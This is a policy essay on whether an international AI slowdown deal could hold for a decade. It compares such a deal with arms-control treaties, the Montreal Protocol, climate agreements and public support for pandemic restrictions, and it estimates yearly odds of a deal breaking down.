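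A rushed slowdown could defeat its own purpose. After a shock, a president might order a six-month halt to large training runs because it is easy to explain. The blogger felipecalerof points out in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that chips and algorithms would keep improving during the halt, so companies could train much stronger models as soon as it ended and make up most of the lost progress. Felipecalerof proposes limits that officials could tighten or loosen as evidence came in, including a cap on the compute companies use for research.

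Both objections are good reasons to draft laws, train inspectors and design legal safeguards before a crisis. A prepared law would be quicker to adopt and probably less harmful than an improvised one. But it would still need a leader who wants to use it. The Cuban missile crisis helped bring about arms control agreements partly because it frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, who had the power to approve them.

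## How long arms-control agreements have lasted

Once leaders have approved an agreement, they and their successors have to keep it. Plan A's deal would have to last 11 years, from 2029 to 2040, and MIRI's halt might have to last for decades. Governments have agreed to limit dangerous weapons many times in the past century, so their record gives a rough idea of how often such agreements last.

The table covers twelve agreements and one plan that governments never adopted. The dates run from the year each agreement took effect, sometimes several years after governments signed it.

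| Agreement | In effect | What it limited | How parties checked compliance | What ended or strained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Never (proposed 1946) | All dangerous nuclear work | International ownership and inspectors | The Soviet Union refused it |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | Battleships, aircraft carriers, size of guns | Countries reported new ships; no inspections | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
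| Nuclear test moratorium | 1958–1961 | All nuclear tests | Each side's own instruments | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963–present | Nuclear tests, except underground | Each side's own instruments | France and China never joined |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970–present | Spread of nuclear weapons to more countries | International inspections | North Korea announced its exit in 2003 and built bombs |
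| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | Defences against long-range missiles | Satellites | The United States withdrew |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975–present | Biological weapons | No inspections | Secret Soviet programme |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Inspections until 2001; satellites | Russia cheated; the United States withdrew |
| START I | 1994–2009 | Long-range nuclear weapons | Inspections, data exchanges, satellites | Expired; New START replaced it in 2011 |
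| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997–present | Chemical weapons | Inspections of military and industrial sites | Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
| Landmine ban | 1999–present | Anti-personnel mines | Members' own reports | Five European members left in 2025–26 |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Long-range nuclear weapons | Inspections until 2020; data exchanges until 2023; satellites | Russia suspended it in 2023; it expired |
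| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 | Iran's nuclear programme | International inspections | The United States left; Iran then exceeded the limits |

The Baruch Plan resembles Plan A more than most of the agreements that governments adopted do. On June 14, 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors. Inspectors would be able to go anywhere, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working.

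Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban and destroy the bombs and then set up controls. Each side asked the other to take the first risk. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan at the end of the year by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. Stalin already had a crash programme to build a bomb, and he had little reason to accept inspectors who would find it or to stop while the United States kept its own weapons.

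The landmine ban shows how quickly members may leave a treaty when they feel threatened. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) says that 122 countries signed it in December 1997. Russia never joined. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided that they might need mines to defend their borders, and all five had left by February 20, 2026. Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty while the war lasts, though Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. Monitors called the withdrawals the treaty's biggest test so far, according to 15min's *Stebėtojai*, a Lithuanian news report. More than 150 countries remain in the treaty, but most do not border Russia.

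### New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and 700 deployed launchers each, according to the Quincy Institute. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* reports that each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year, less often than under START I. The two countries also exchanged data twice a year and told each other when they moved or converted weapons.

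In March 2020 the United States and Russia paused inspections under New START because of Covid-19. In February 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, the longest extension it allowed. Inspections had still not resumed when Russia invaded Ukraine a year later. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors, saying that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. Al Jazeera's *Ten times countries decided to exit international agreements* reports that Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation on February 21, 2023. Russia said it would respect the numerical limits, but both sides soon stopped exchanging data. *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't* (Albertson, 2026) calls what remained a "hollow shell".

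Negotiators did not produce a replacement. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said talks were impossible while American policy towards Russia stayed so hostile, according to TIME. A year before the treaty expired, the Arms Control Association's *Life After New START* noted that New START had been hard to negotiate quickly even though both countries wanted a deal and could copy from START I. Putin then offered to keep to the limits for one more year. Trump declined and said he would pursue a "new era of arms control", according to the association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026).

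New START expired on February 5, 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal under which the United States and Russia would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. When the six months ended, there was no dialogue, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ. Trump, Putin and Xi agreed on November 19 to discuss nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement laid out no steps towards limits. Xi's own statement, however, left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first.

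Inspectors worked for only nine of the treaty's 15 years. A pandemic interrupted the inspections, and a war unrelated to the treaty kept them from resuming. The stoppage was not a response to detected cheating. The gap was tolerable because countries build missiles slowly and satellites can see silos and submarines. A similar gap in an AI deal would be much more dangerous, since a developer can train a new model in months and satellites cannot distinguish training from running an existing model.

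### The secret Soviet biological weapons programme

The United States gave up biological weapons on its own in 1969. President Nixon's advisers thought they had little military use for a country with nuclear weapons. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned its members from developing or stockpiling them but had no inspections. The Soviet Union had long opposed intrusive inspections, and the United States saw little to lose from a ban on weapons it had already renounced.

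The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention, then used it as cover for a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. By 1974, a year before the convention took effect, Soviet leaders had set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made medicines and vaccines but secretly developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but the United States had no right to send inspectors, and some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

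Proof of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes and defected to Britain in October 1989. The British and American governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev privately. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the programme had existed. The United States still accuses Russia of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention.

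One of the convention's leading members violated it on a huge scale for at least 17 years. The convention remains in force with 189 parties, and none has ever withdrawn, but a country that plans to cheat in secret has no reason to leave.

The episode is a warning about AI because a pharmaceutical institute and a weapons laboratory use much of the same equipment, just as a data centre can serve customers or train a forbidden model. But Plan A and the MIRI draft would include inspections and incentives for whistleblowers, which the convention lacked. Pasechnik's defection suggests whistleblowers might help, though he came forward about 15 years after Biopreparat began, which would be far too late for an AI deal.

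### The American exit from the ABM Treaty

The 1972 ABM Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited defences against long-range missiles, on the reasoning that if one side could shoot down missiles, the other would build more. Each country could defend two sites, soon reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors at each. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares the treaty to an AI deal because both countries gave up a possible military advantage by limiting future as well as existing technology.

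The treaty survived a serious breach. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty allowed early-warning radars only at a country's edge, facing outwards, so that they could not guide a national missile defence. The Soviet Union insisted for years that the radar was for tracking satellites, but admitted the violation in 1989 and tore the radar down. The United States complained throughout but stayed in the treaty, partly because neither country had a missile defence that worked well.

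The United States left the treaty, although it had followed it more closely than the Soviet Union had. By 2001 the Soviet Union had collapsed, North Korea had tested a long-range missile, and American missile defences looked more promising. Many Republicans had wanted to end the treaty for years. On December 13, 2001, President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, saying that the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people". Congress did not vote on the decision. Thirty-two members of the House sued, and a federal judge dismissed the case.

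Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but did little about it at first. The day after it took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty on multiple-warhead missiles that had never come into force. In 2018 Putin unveiled new nuclear weapons, which he presented as a response to American missile defences. Several of them would probably have been hard to include in a replacement for New START.

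The United States left the ABM Treaty lawfully, in six months. An American president who decided that AI was controllable, or that a new rival had appeared, could leave an AI treaty the same way. The INF Treaty ended somewhat differently, because cheating came before withdrawal. Russian leaders had doubted the treaty's value for about a decade, and their 2016 foreign policy plan omitted it from a list of arms agreements they promised to honour, as the Carnegie Endowment (2018) notes. The United States publicly accused Russia of a breach in 2014 but stayed in the treaty for another five years.

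### What the history implies for an 11-year deal

A simple way to turn this history into a forecast is to assume that an agreement has the same chance of ending each year, *h*. It survives one year with probability 1 − *h*, and *T* years with probability

(1 − *h*)^*T*

If *h*, the yearly chance that the deal ends, is 3%, the deal has a 72% chance of lasting Plan A's 11 years. At 5%, that falls to 57%, and at 10%, to 31%. Small differences in *h* therefore matter a great deal, and they matter even more for MIRI's halt, which would have only a 36% chance of lasting 20 years if *h* were 5%.

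One estimate of *h* is the number of agreements that ended divided by the combined number of years the agreements were in effect. The twelve agreements were in effect for a combined 338 years up to December 2026, and six of them ended. START I does not count as ended because a successor replaced it, and the landmine ban does not because most members stayed. The result is 1.8% a year, but it depends heavily on the choice of cases.

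| Cases | Endings | Years in effect | *h* | Chance of lasting 11 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve, plus the treaties on Antarctica, outer space and the seabed | 6 | 517 | 1.2% | 88% |
| All twelve | 6 | 338 | 1.8% | 82% |
| Six in which great powers limited major weapons programmes of their own | 5 | 107 | 4.7% | 59% |
| The same six, counting only the years since 2000 | 3 | 47 | 6.4% | 48% |
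| The same six and the Biological Weapons Convention, up to the first serious breach or suspension | 6 | 74 | 8.1% | 39% |

The six great-power cases are the Washington Naval Treaty, the test moratorium, the ABM and INF Treaties, START I and New START. They are the most useful comparison because an AI deal would also require rivals to limit something they value highly. The choice of cases is open to dispute. Adding the 1963 test ban would cut *h* to 2.9% and raise the chance of lasting 11 years to 72%, but it seems better to leave that treaty out because the superpowers could continue testing underground. Adding two European treaties, on conventional forces and on surveillance flights, would raise *h* slightly, to 5.0%.

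The last row dates the INF breach to a suspicious Russian missile test in 2008 and the ABM breach to the discovery of the radar in 1983. It counts the Biological Weapons Convention as broken from its first day and excludes smaller cheating, such as the overweight cruisers that Japan and Italy built in the interwar years.

Five endings are too few for a precise estimate. A standard 95% confidence interval for the great-power row puts the chance of an agreement ending at 1.5% to 11% a year, so the chance of one lasting 11 years could be anywhere from 28% to 85%, even if these are the right cases to use.

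Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's own creators see about a 48% chance that their deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. That is about 6% a year, close to the rate for great-power deals since 2000. The AI Futures Project has asked other researchers to study the base rate more seriously and to consider how an AI deal would differ from past agreements.

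#### Why a constant yearly chance is too simple

An agreement's risk of ending changes over time. Five of the six great-power deals formally lasted at least 11 years, a higher share than the 59% in the table, because governments rarely abandon a treaty they have just negotiated. Of all twelve agreements, only the test moratorium and the Iran deal ended sooner, and they were also the only two that governments never made into binding treaties. The moratorium consisted of separate government announcements. President Obama did not submit the Iran deal to the Senate as a treaty, which made it easy for Trump to leave.

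The results are worse if a deal must have gone 11 years without a serious breach or suspension. Four of the seven agreements in the last row meet that standard, and the exceptions are the test moratorium, the Biological Weapons Convention and the ABM Treaty.

Plan A could also become more likely to collapse over time, because it requires the hardest restraint in the late 2030s. If the yearly chance of collapse were 3% from 2029 to 2035 and 10% from then until 2040, the deal would have a 49% chance of lasting until 2040, and more than two-thirds of the risk would come in the last five years.

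A deal that breaks down early may still be useful. If the risk of breakdown is 5% a year, a deal meant to last 11 years would last a little more than eight on average, and researchers could use that time to work on safety. But a breakdown could leave the world worse off than before. The AI Futures Project acknowledges an objection by the researcher Tom Davidson, who calls the extra compute that companies would build under Plan A "dry tinder". Companies would have far more chips than they have today, and if the rules collapsed, they could quickly use them to build stronger AI. Limiting the total number of chips would reduce this danger, but also the economic growth that is supposed to make the deal popular.

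### Why past treaties may be a misleading guide

These estimates cover only agreements that governments accepted. The Baruch Plan, which never began, does not lower the survival rate. Neither does the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, which the US Senate rejected in 1999 and which has never come into force. Negotiators tend to finish the deals that are easiest to keep and give up on the others. If an unusual crisis pushed governments into a deal as demanding as Plan A, that deal might well be more fragile than the treaties in the table.

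In work discussed by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a conservative American research group, Michaela Dodge finds that arms-control agreements have usually become possible only after hostility between rivals has eased, though many people expect the agreements themselves to improve relations. Treaties that lasted may therefore owe much of their success to good relations, which would also explain why so many ended in the same period. *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (Messmer, 2026) calls the 1990s and early 2000s a "golden age" of nuclear arms control, but says that over the past 20 years the United States and Russia have ignored, suspended, left or violated a wide range of agreements. If treaties do depend on good relations in this way, the fate of an AI deal would depend more on relations between the United States and China than on its terms.

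The argument is more persuasive about how deals begin than about how they end. The superpowers kept the ABM Treaty through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the war scare of 1983, and the United States withdrew when its relations with Russia were fairly good. The Partial Test Ban Treaty has survived every crisis since 1963.

Some of the longest-lived agreements limited things that few governments wanted. In 1971, governments agreed to ban nuclear weapons from the seabed, where nobody had serious plans to put them. Including three treaties of this kind raises the 11-year survival rate from 82% to 88%. The Soviet Union did want biological weapons, and it broke the ban on them immediately.

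Other biases make the record too pessimistic a guide to how long an AI deal would last. Several of the treaties that failed had weak monitoring or none. Leaders would also presumably sign something like Plan A because they feared that AI could cause human extinction, a motive that no leader had for joining the Washington Naval Treaty. That fear might help to keep them in the deal.

### Research on why countries leave treaties

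*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) found that lawyers and political scientists had largely ignored treaty withdrawal, even though clauses that allow countries to leave are very common. Countries often leave agreements legally, so data on violations miss many of the ways agreements fail.

The legal form of an American commitment seems to affect how long it lasts. Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, compared treaties approved by two-thirds of the Senate with agreements approved by ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress, and found that the treaties lasted longer. An AI deal approved by joint resolution, which is the easier route, might therefore be less durable. Part of the difference may be due to which deals presidents send to the Senate. A deal that can win 67 votes already has support in both parties, so it would probably last longer whatever its legal form.

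In *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, Bang-Jensen distinguishes two patterns of treaty withdrawal and argues that a country's tendency towards either depends on a combination of country and treaty characteristics, including public trust in political institutions and how legally demanding the treaty is. An AI deal would have to be very demanding to work, and many Americans distrust their government.

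Other research on international organisations suggests that members tend to leave when their interests diverge from other members' and when other countries have left. The landmine withdrawals fit that pattern, since five neighbours with the same fear left within about two months of each other. A US–China deal would end if either country left.

### How AI differs from weapons already limited

CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* uses past cases to examine whether countries would want to limit military AI and whether they could. On both counts, frontier AI looks harder to limit than most of the weapons in the table.

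#### Dual use

Most arms-control treaties deal with objects that have only a military purpose, such as warheads and mines. The National Institute for Public Policy has published an argument against treating AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose technology useful in almost every industry. A government that limits frontier AI also limits the medical research and software that the same models would produce, whereas giving up a missile takes away nothing its citizens use.

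An arms-control agreement can last even when the technology it covers has both civilian and military uses. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets countries have nuclear power while inspectors check that they aren't building bombs, and the Chemical Weapons Convention covers factories that make ordinary products. But a chemical company can avoid making nerve gas and still make nearly everything its customers want. AI customers want more capable models, and a drastic slowdown would limit capability.

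#### Private developers

Governments can order nuclear missiles scrapped because they own them, but frontier AI belongs to private companies, which can sue, lobby and campaign for withdrawal from an agreement. Ferguson (2026) sees little real regulation of either the race between companies or the one between superpowers. An AI deal would have to restrain both, because if it covered only the governments' own projects, companies could continue the race on their behalf.

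The Chemical Weapons Convention is again the best precedent. The main American chemical industry association supported it, partly because countries that stayed out would face trade restrictions. But AI companies would lose much more under a decade-long ceiling than chemical makers lost under the convention.

#### Speed

A treaty is easier to keep if the thing it limits changes slowly. The warheads and launchers that New START counted in 2026 were much like those of 2011, and many were the same ones. When the Washington Naval Treaty capped the total tonnage of battleships, navies competed in building cruisers, which had no such cap, and governments needed another treaty in 1930 to limit them. AI developers could similarly work around a limit on training compute by finding better algorithms or data, or by using more compute to run a model after training it.

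Negotiators took eight years to extend limits from battleships to cruisers. An AI deal would need to adjust its limits much faster, and every adjustment would reopen the bargaining. Friedman argues that monitoring can show whether a country has broken a rule but cannot give the country a reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change.

#### Economic value

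Arms control often saves money. The Washington Naval Treaty spared its members an expensive round of battleship building, which gave finance ministers good reason to like it. A drastic AI slowdown would instead cost money, and the loss would probably grow each year as the gap widened between the AI people had and the AI they could have had. Plan A would reduce this loss by allowing fast growth below the ceiling, but a government in a recession might still see raising the ceiling as a cheap stimulus.

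#### The gain from cheating

A country that secretly built 50 extra warheads under New START would have gained almost nothing, because each side already had enough to destroy the other. Nuclear treaties could therefore tolerate some cheating. If superintelligence is as powerful as supporters of a slowdown believe, one successful violation could give the violator a decisive advantage that restoring the treaty could not undo. Both sides would therefore be more nervous about small ambiguities, such as a power cut at a monitoring station or an unexplained purchase of chips.

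#### Where AI may be easier

An AI deal would have some advantages. Anthrax grows in equipment that any brewery could buy, but the few companies and factories that make advanced chips are all in the United States, China or countries that depend closely on one of them, as Astral Codex Ten points out. The US and Chinese governments already restrict trade in chips or the materials for them, so a deal could build on existing controls.

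The largest data centres, like battleships, are also hard to hide. Battleships took years to build in a few known shipyards, so navies usually knew roughly what their rivals had. Even without inspectors, the treaty limits on battleships held fairly well until Japan decided to leave because its leaders wanted a larger navy than the treaty allowed. They gave two years' notice.

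## What costly civilian restrictions show about public consent

Unlike most arms treaties, a drastic AI slowdown would keep ordinary people and businesses from having something they want, for a benefit that everyone shares. Governments asked for similar sacrifices when they phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, tried to cut greenhouse gases, and restricted daily life during the Covid-19 pandemic.

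### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine survives its reactions with ozone, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) cites a 1971 estimate that each 1% loss of ozone would cause 7,000 more skin cancers a year.

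Americans responded quickly, partly because spray cans were easy to give up. They cut their purchases by more than half, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs from most aerosols. But producers fought broader limits. An executive at DuPont, the largest CFC maker, told senators the theory was "purely speculative". European governments listened to their own chemical companies' warnings about lost jobs and relied on voluntary codes for years.

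In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. People could picture a "hole," and a measured loss was harder to dismiss than a theory.

DuPont changed its position in 1986 and supported an international freeze on CFC emissions. It had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely, but by 1986 it had made good progress on them. Sunstein thinks DuPont's motives remain unclear. The company may have worried about its reputation, or expected to beat foreign competitors in selling the replacements. It also had little to lose, since CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue.

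Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. They tightened the limits in 1990 and 1992, by which time rich countries had agreed to stop making CFCs by 1996. The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously. The Environmental Protection Agency had estimated that the treaty would bring the country about $3.6 trillion in benefits at a cost of about $21 billion, and that the benefits would far exceed the cost even if no other country took part. Sunstein concludes that the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma over ozone, because it would have gained by acting alone.

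Other countries had less reason to join, so the treaty restricted trade with those that stayed out and helped poorer members comply. Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop selling to them. A country that stayed out would lose markets and supplies, and companies could not escape the limits by moving production there. Poorer members got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a Multilateral Fund helped them pay for the change. China and India had refused to join without such help. Donors promised $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if the two countries joined, and both had done so by 1992. Contributions had reached nearly $5.1 billion by May 2023, according to UNEP's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*.

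All 198 parties to the treaty have phased out 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, about 1.8 million tonnes when weighted by how much ozone each gas destroys. UNEP expects ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. But in 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and in 2019 a team traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply. The scientists could detect the violation by sampling the air, without entering a factory.

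### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. China and India had no targets. A few months earlier, the US Senate had voted 95–0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton signed Kyoto but never submitted it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

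Sunstein attributes the contrast between Kyoto and Montreal mainly to what American officials thought each treaty would cost. Prominent estimates suggested that the United States would lose from Kyoto even if every other party complied. Sunstein does not endorse those figures, and some economists thought they understated the damage from warming. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that Sunstein had underestimated how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and how much further the necessary measures must go. The two explanations are compatible, because a country that burns fuel for nearly everything it does will face high costs when it tries to stop.

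Sunstein expected many countries to miss their Kyoto targets. The countries that stayed in the protocol met theirs, though some bought credits from elsewhere and several former communist countries did so because their industries had collapsed after 1990. Canada, which was far above its target, announced its withdrawal in 2011. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012, mostly in countries without targets.

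Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement gave up binding targets so that nearly every country would join. Each government sets its own pledge and must report its progress, but it is not legally required to meet the pledge. President Obama could therefore join without a Senate vote, and later presidents could leave just as easily. The United States left in November 2020 under Trump, rejoined in February 2021 under Biden, and left again in January 2026 under Trump. No other country has left. Global emissions still reached a record in 2024, although forecasts of future warming have come down since 2015, partly because solar panels and batteries became much cheaper.

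When cuts are expensive and substitutes are incomplete, governments seem to end up with either strict terms that a vital country refuses or weak terms that almost everyone accepts. Weak terms can still help with climate change, because each tonne of emissions avoided reduces the harm a little. They would help much less with a drastic AI slowdown if one country that kept racing could cause the whole catastrophe.

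Climate policy also shows that voters can reject a cost even when the government pays them back. France cancelled a planned rise in fuel taxes in December 2018 after weeks of "yellow vest" protests. Canada tried to avoid that reaction by giving households most of the money from its carbon tax on fuel, and the typical household received more in rebates than it paid in tax. Many Canadians underestimated the rebate, but they saw the price of petrol every week. The opposition campaigned to "axe the tax", and a new prime minister from the governing party ended it in April 2025. This is a bad sign for plans like Plan A that rely on a dividend to keep voters content, although Plan A's payments would be much harder to overlook.

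### What people accepted during the pandemic

In 2020 the World Health Organization warned governments about "pandemic fatigue", a gradual loss of motivation to follow health advice. Studies over the next two years found that people tired of some restrictions, but did not find a steady decline in support for all of them.

For *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time*, De Wit, de Ridder and colleagues (2023) followed 54,010 people in the Netherlands from April 2020 to May 2021. Average support for every measure stayed above the midpoint of a five-point scale. Support for masks rose slightly after the autumn of 2020, while support for limits on visitors at home fell by more than a full point within a year. Support for the social limits fell fastest among young people, who faced less danger from the virus and gave up more of their social lives. The participants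 were volunteers and unusually well educated, so the true level of support was probably lower. But De Wit and colleagues also describe a study of 14 countries that found a similar pattern, with mask-wearing increasing while people became less willing to stay at home and avoid gatherings.

Fear seems to have revived support when the danger returned. *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence* (Gootjes, de Wit et al., 2025) found that Dutch support for most measures fell until September 2021, rose that November as the pandemic worsened, and then fell again. People's behavior changed less. But fear was not always enough to keep people apart. *Population Adherence to Infection Control Behaviors* found that people in Hong Kong kept less distance from others in December 2020 than in March, even though cases and deaths had risen.

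Surveys in Israel show how much trust and money affected people's willingness to quarantine. In *Public conformism with health regulation is crumbling*, Bodas, Wine and Peleg (2023) asked samples of at least 500 adults whether they would obey a quarantine order, first if the state covered their lost wages and then if it did not.

| Israeli adults who... | Early 2020 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
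| Strongly trusted official health instructions | 75% | 25% |
| Were very worried about the outbreak | 67% | 42% |
| Would quarantine if the state covered lost wages | Nearly 100% | 81% |
| Would quarantine without pay | 60–70% | 38% |

People who trusted the instructions were more likely to say they would comply without pay. Part of the decline was reasonable, since most Israelis had been vaccinated by 2022 and the new variant was milder. But compensation mattered at least as much at the end as at the beginning, when fear was highest.

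Records of people's movements also suggest that income support helped people comply with stay-at-home orders. *Gimme Shelter. Social Distancing and Income Support in Times of Pandemic* (Aminjonov, Bargain and Bernard, 2021) compared travel to work across 729 regions of Africa, Latin America and Asia. Relative to normal levels, the orders reduced this travel by about five percentage points less in a country's poorer regions than in its richer ones. Where governments paid people who could not work, the gap shrank to less than two points. The payments probably enabled people to obey an order they already thought sensible.

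The length of a restriction may matter more than its severity. De Wit and colleagues cite a German experiment in which people objected mainly to a lockdown's length, and much less to the number of activities it covered. *Health versus income amid COVID-19* reports a survey in which the median respondent was willing to stay at home for about 60 days, and people with lower incomes would accept less time.

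A ten-year slowdown is less hopeless than that figure might suggest, because most people would keep their jobs, their friends and the AI they already use, and giving up future improvements hurts less than staying indoors. But during the pandemic, governments could point to hospital admissions when they asked people to accept restrictions for longer. A successful AI slowdown would produce no such numbers, and a long period without a disaster could convince voters that the danger had been exaggerated.

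Leaders can also give up before the public does. Gootjes and colleagues note that worries about public fatigue led Britain to delay or loosen restrictions several times in 2020, which probably caused many deaths. A president who assumes that voters would reject a long limit on AI might not propose one.

### How AI compares

| | Ozone | Climate | Pandemic | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Visible harm** | A measured hole; a familiar cancer | Gradual; hard to tie to one cause | Deaths within weeks | Minor incidents; the worst harm is a forecast |
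| **Available substitute** | Good ones within years | Partial, and improving | Few before vaccines | Existing AI and narrow tools, for some uses |
| **Concentration of losers** | A few firms with other products to sell | Whole industries, their regions, drivers | Nearly everyone; the young and low-paid most | A few firms and their investors first, then users |
| **Compensation** | A fund for poorer countries | Patchy | Income support in many countries | Proposals only |
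| **Ease of checking** | High: few factories, and air samples | Fairly high for fuel use | High for shops, low for homes | High for large data centres, low for algorithms |

AI most resembles the ozone case in its small number of producers, but what those producers would lose makes the comparison less encouraging. DuPont could give up CFCs and remain a huge chemical company, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business to fall back on. Compensation on the scale of the Montreal Protocol's fund would also do little, since contributions to the fund over more than three decades equal less than three days of what the five largest investors in AI were on course to spend in 2026.

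Compliance with the Montreal Protocol also became easier over time, because companies had less reason to make CFCs once the replacements worked. A pause in AI could become harder to keep. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop developing frontier AI while their computing power keeps growing. With more computing power, a country that cheats can reach the frontier sooner, so its rival has less time to respond and needs costlier monitoring. In the paper's main example, the deal is worth keeping for about 19 months, or 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. These numbers depend on invented payoffs, but a pause would plausibly become harder to keep wherever the supply of chips keeps growing.

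### Could narrow AI be the substitute?

Supporters of a slowdown can argue that much of what people want from AI does not require superintelligence. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, helps biologists study diseases but cannot run a company or plan a cyberattack. Other specialised systems forecast the weather or read medical scans. A government could restrict general systems while allowing, or even funding, many narrow ones.

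The ozone case supports this argument. No single chemical replaced CFCs. Manufacturers switched to different gases in refrigerators and spray cans, and electronics firms found ways to clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning. Companies also had more reason to develop alternatives once they expected limits. A credible limit on general AI might similarly redirect money and researchers towards narrow tools, so governments would not have to wait until those tools were ready before acting.

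One objection to replacing general AI with narrow AI is that customers are largely buying generality. A refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold, but a collection of specialised programs does not replace an assistant that can both write software and review contracts. Investors have paid for the prospect of AI that can do most human work, which protein models do not offer. Armed forces would be even harder to satisfy, because a country limited to narrow AI might be helpless against a rival with superintelligence, whereas giving up CFCs did not weaken a country against neighbours that kept them.

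Narrow AI tools are not automatically safe. A program that designs medicines can also design poisons, and one that only writes code could speed up the development of general AI. Similarly, the hydrofluorocarbons that replaced CFCs spare the ozone layer, but the most widely used ones warm the planet, on average, about 2,500 times as much per ton as carbon dioxide. Governments agreed in 2016 to phase them down as well.

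The public would therefore probably accept narrow AI as a substitute more readily than companies or the armed forces would. Patients may not care whether a general or a specialised system found their medicine, which would make a limit easier for a politician to defend. But in the 1980s the substitutes also won over the main producer. Narrow AI is unlikely to win over AI developers unless it becomes a large enough business to replace the one they would be giving up.

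## What would hold a slowdown together for a decade

A government can adopt a slowdown while people are frightened and before most of the losses occur. Later governments would have to maintain it without visible proof that it was working. Meanwhile, the forgone medicines and profits would add up, the leaders who signed the deal would leave office, and the benefits of cheating might grow.

Domestic reforms often fail after they become law. Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* traces what happened after Congress passed several celebrated reforms, including changes to taxes, farm subsidies and airline regulation. These reforms served the general public but had few powerful groups behind them, and Kelman (2008) notes in *How to sustain reforms* that most of them eroded. A drastic AI slowdown would have the same weakness and would also face a foreign rival.

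### A pause that gets harder to keep

The economist Li Gan's model shows how a deal between two countries could become unstable even if both obey it. The countries stop improving frontier AI but continue safety research, and one is six months ahead. Both keep adding chips, doubling their computing power every six months. Research has diminishing returns to compute, so each country's research capacity doubles only once a year.

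Gan assumes that if the trailing country secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen frontier. That is longer than its six-month lag because about four-fifths of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has fewer left to copy as it catches up. If it waits a year before cheating, it has more chips and needs only 8.6 months. If it waits two years, it needs 5.7. The longer it waits, the less time the leader has to respond, even though the gap between the two countries' declared AI systems stays the same.

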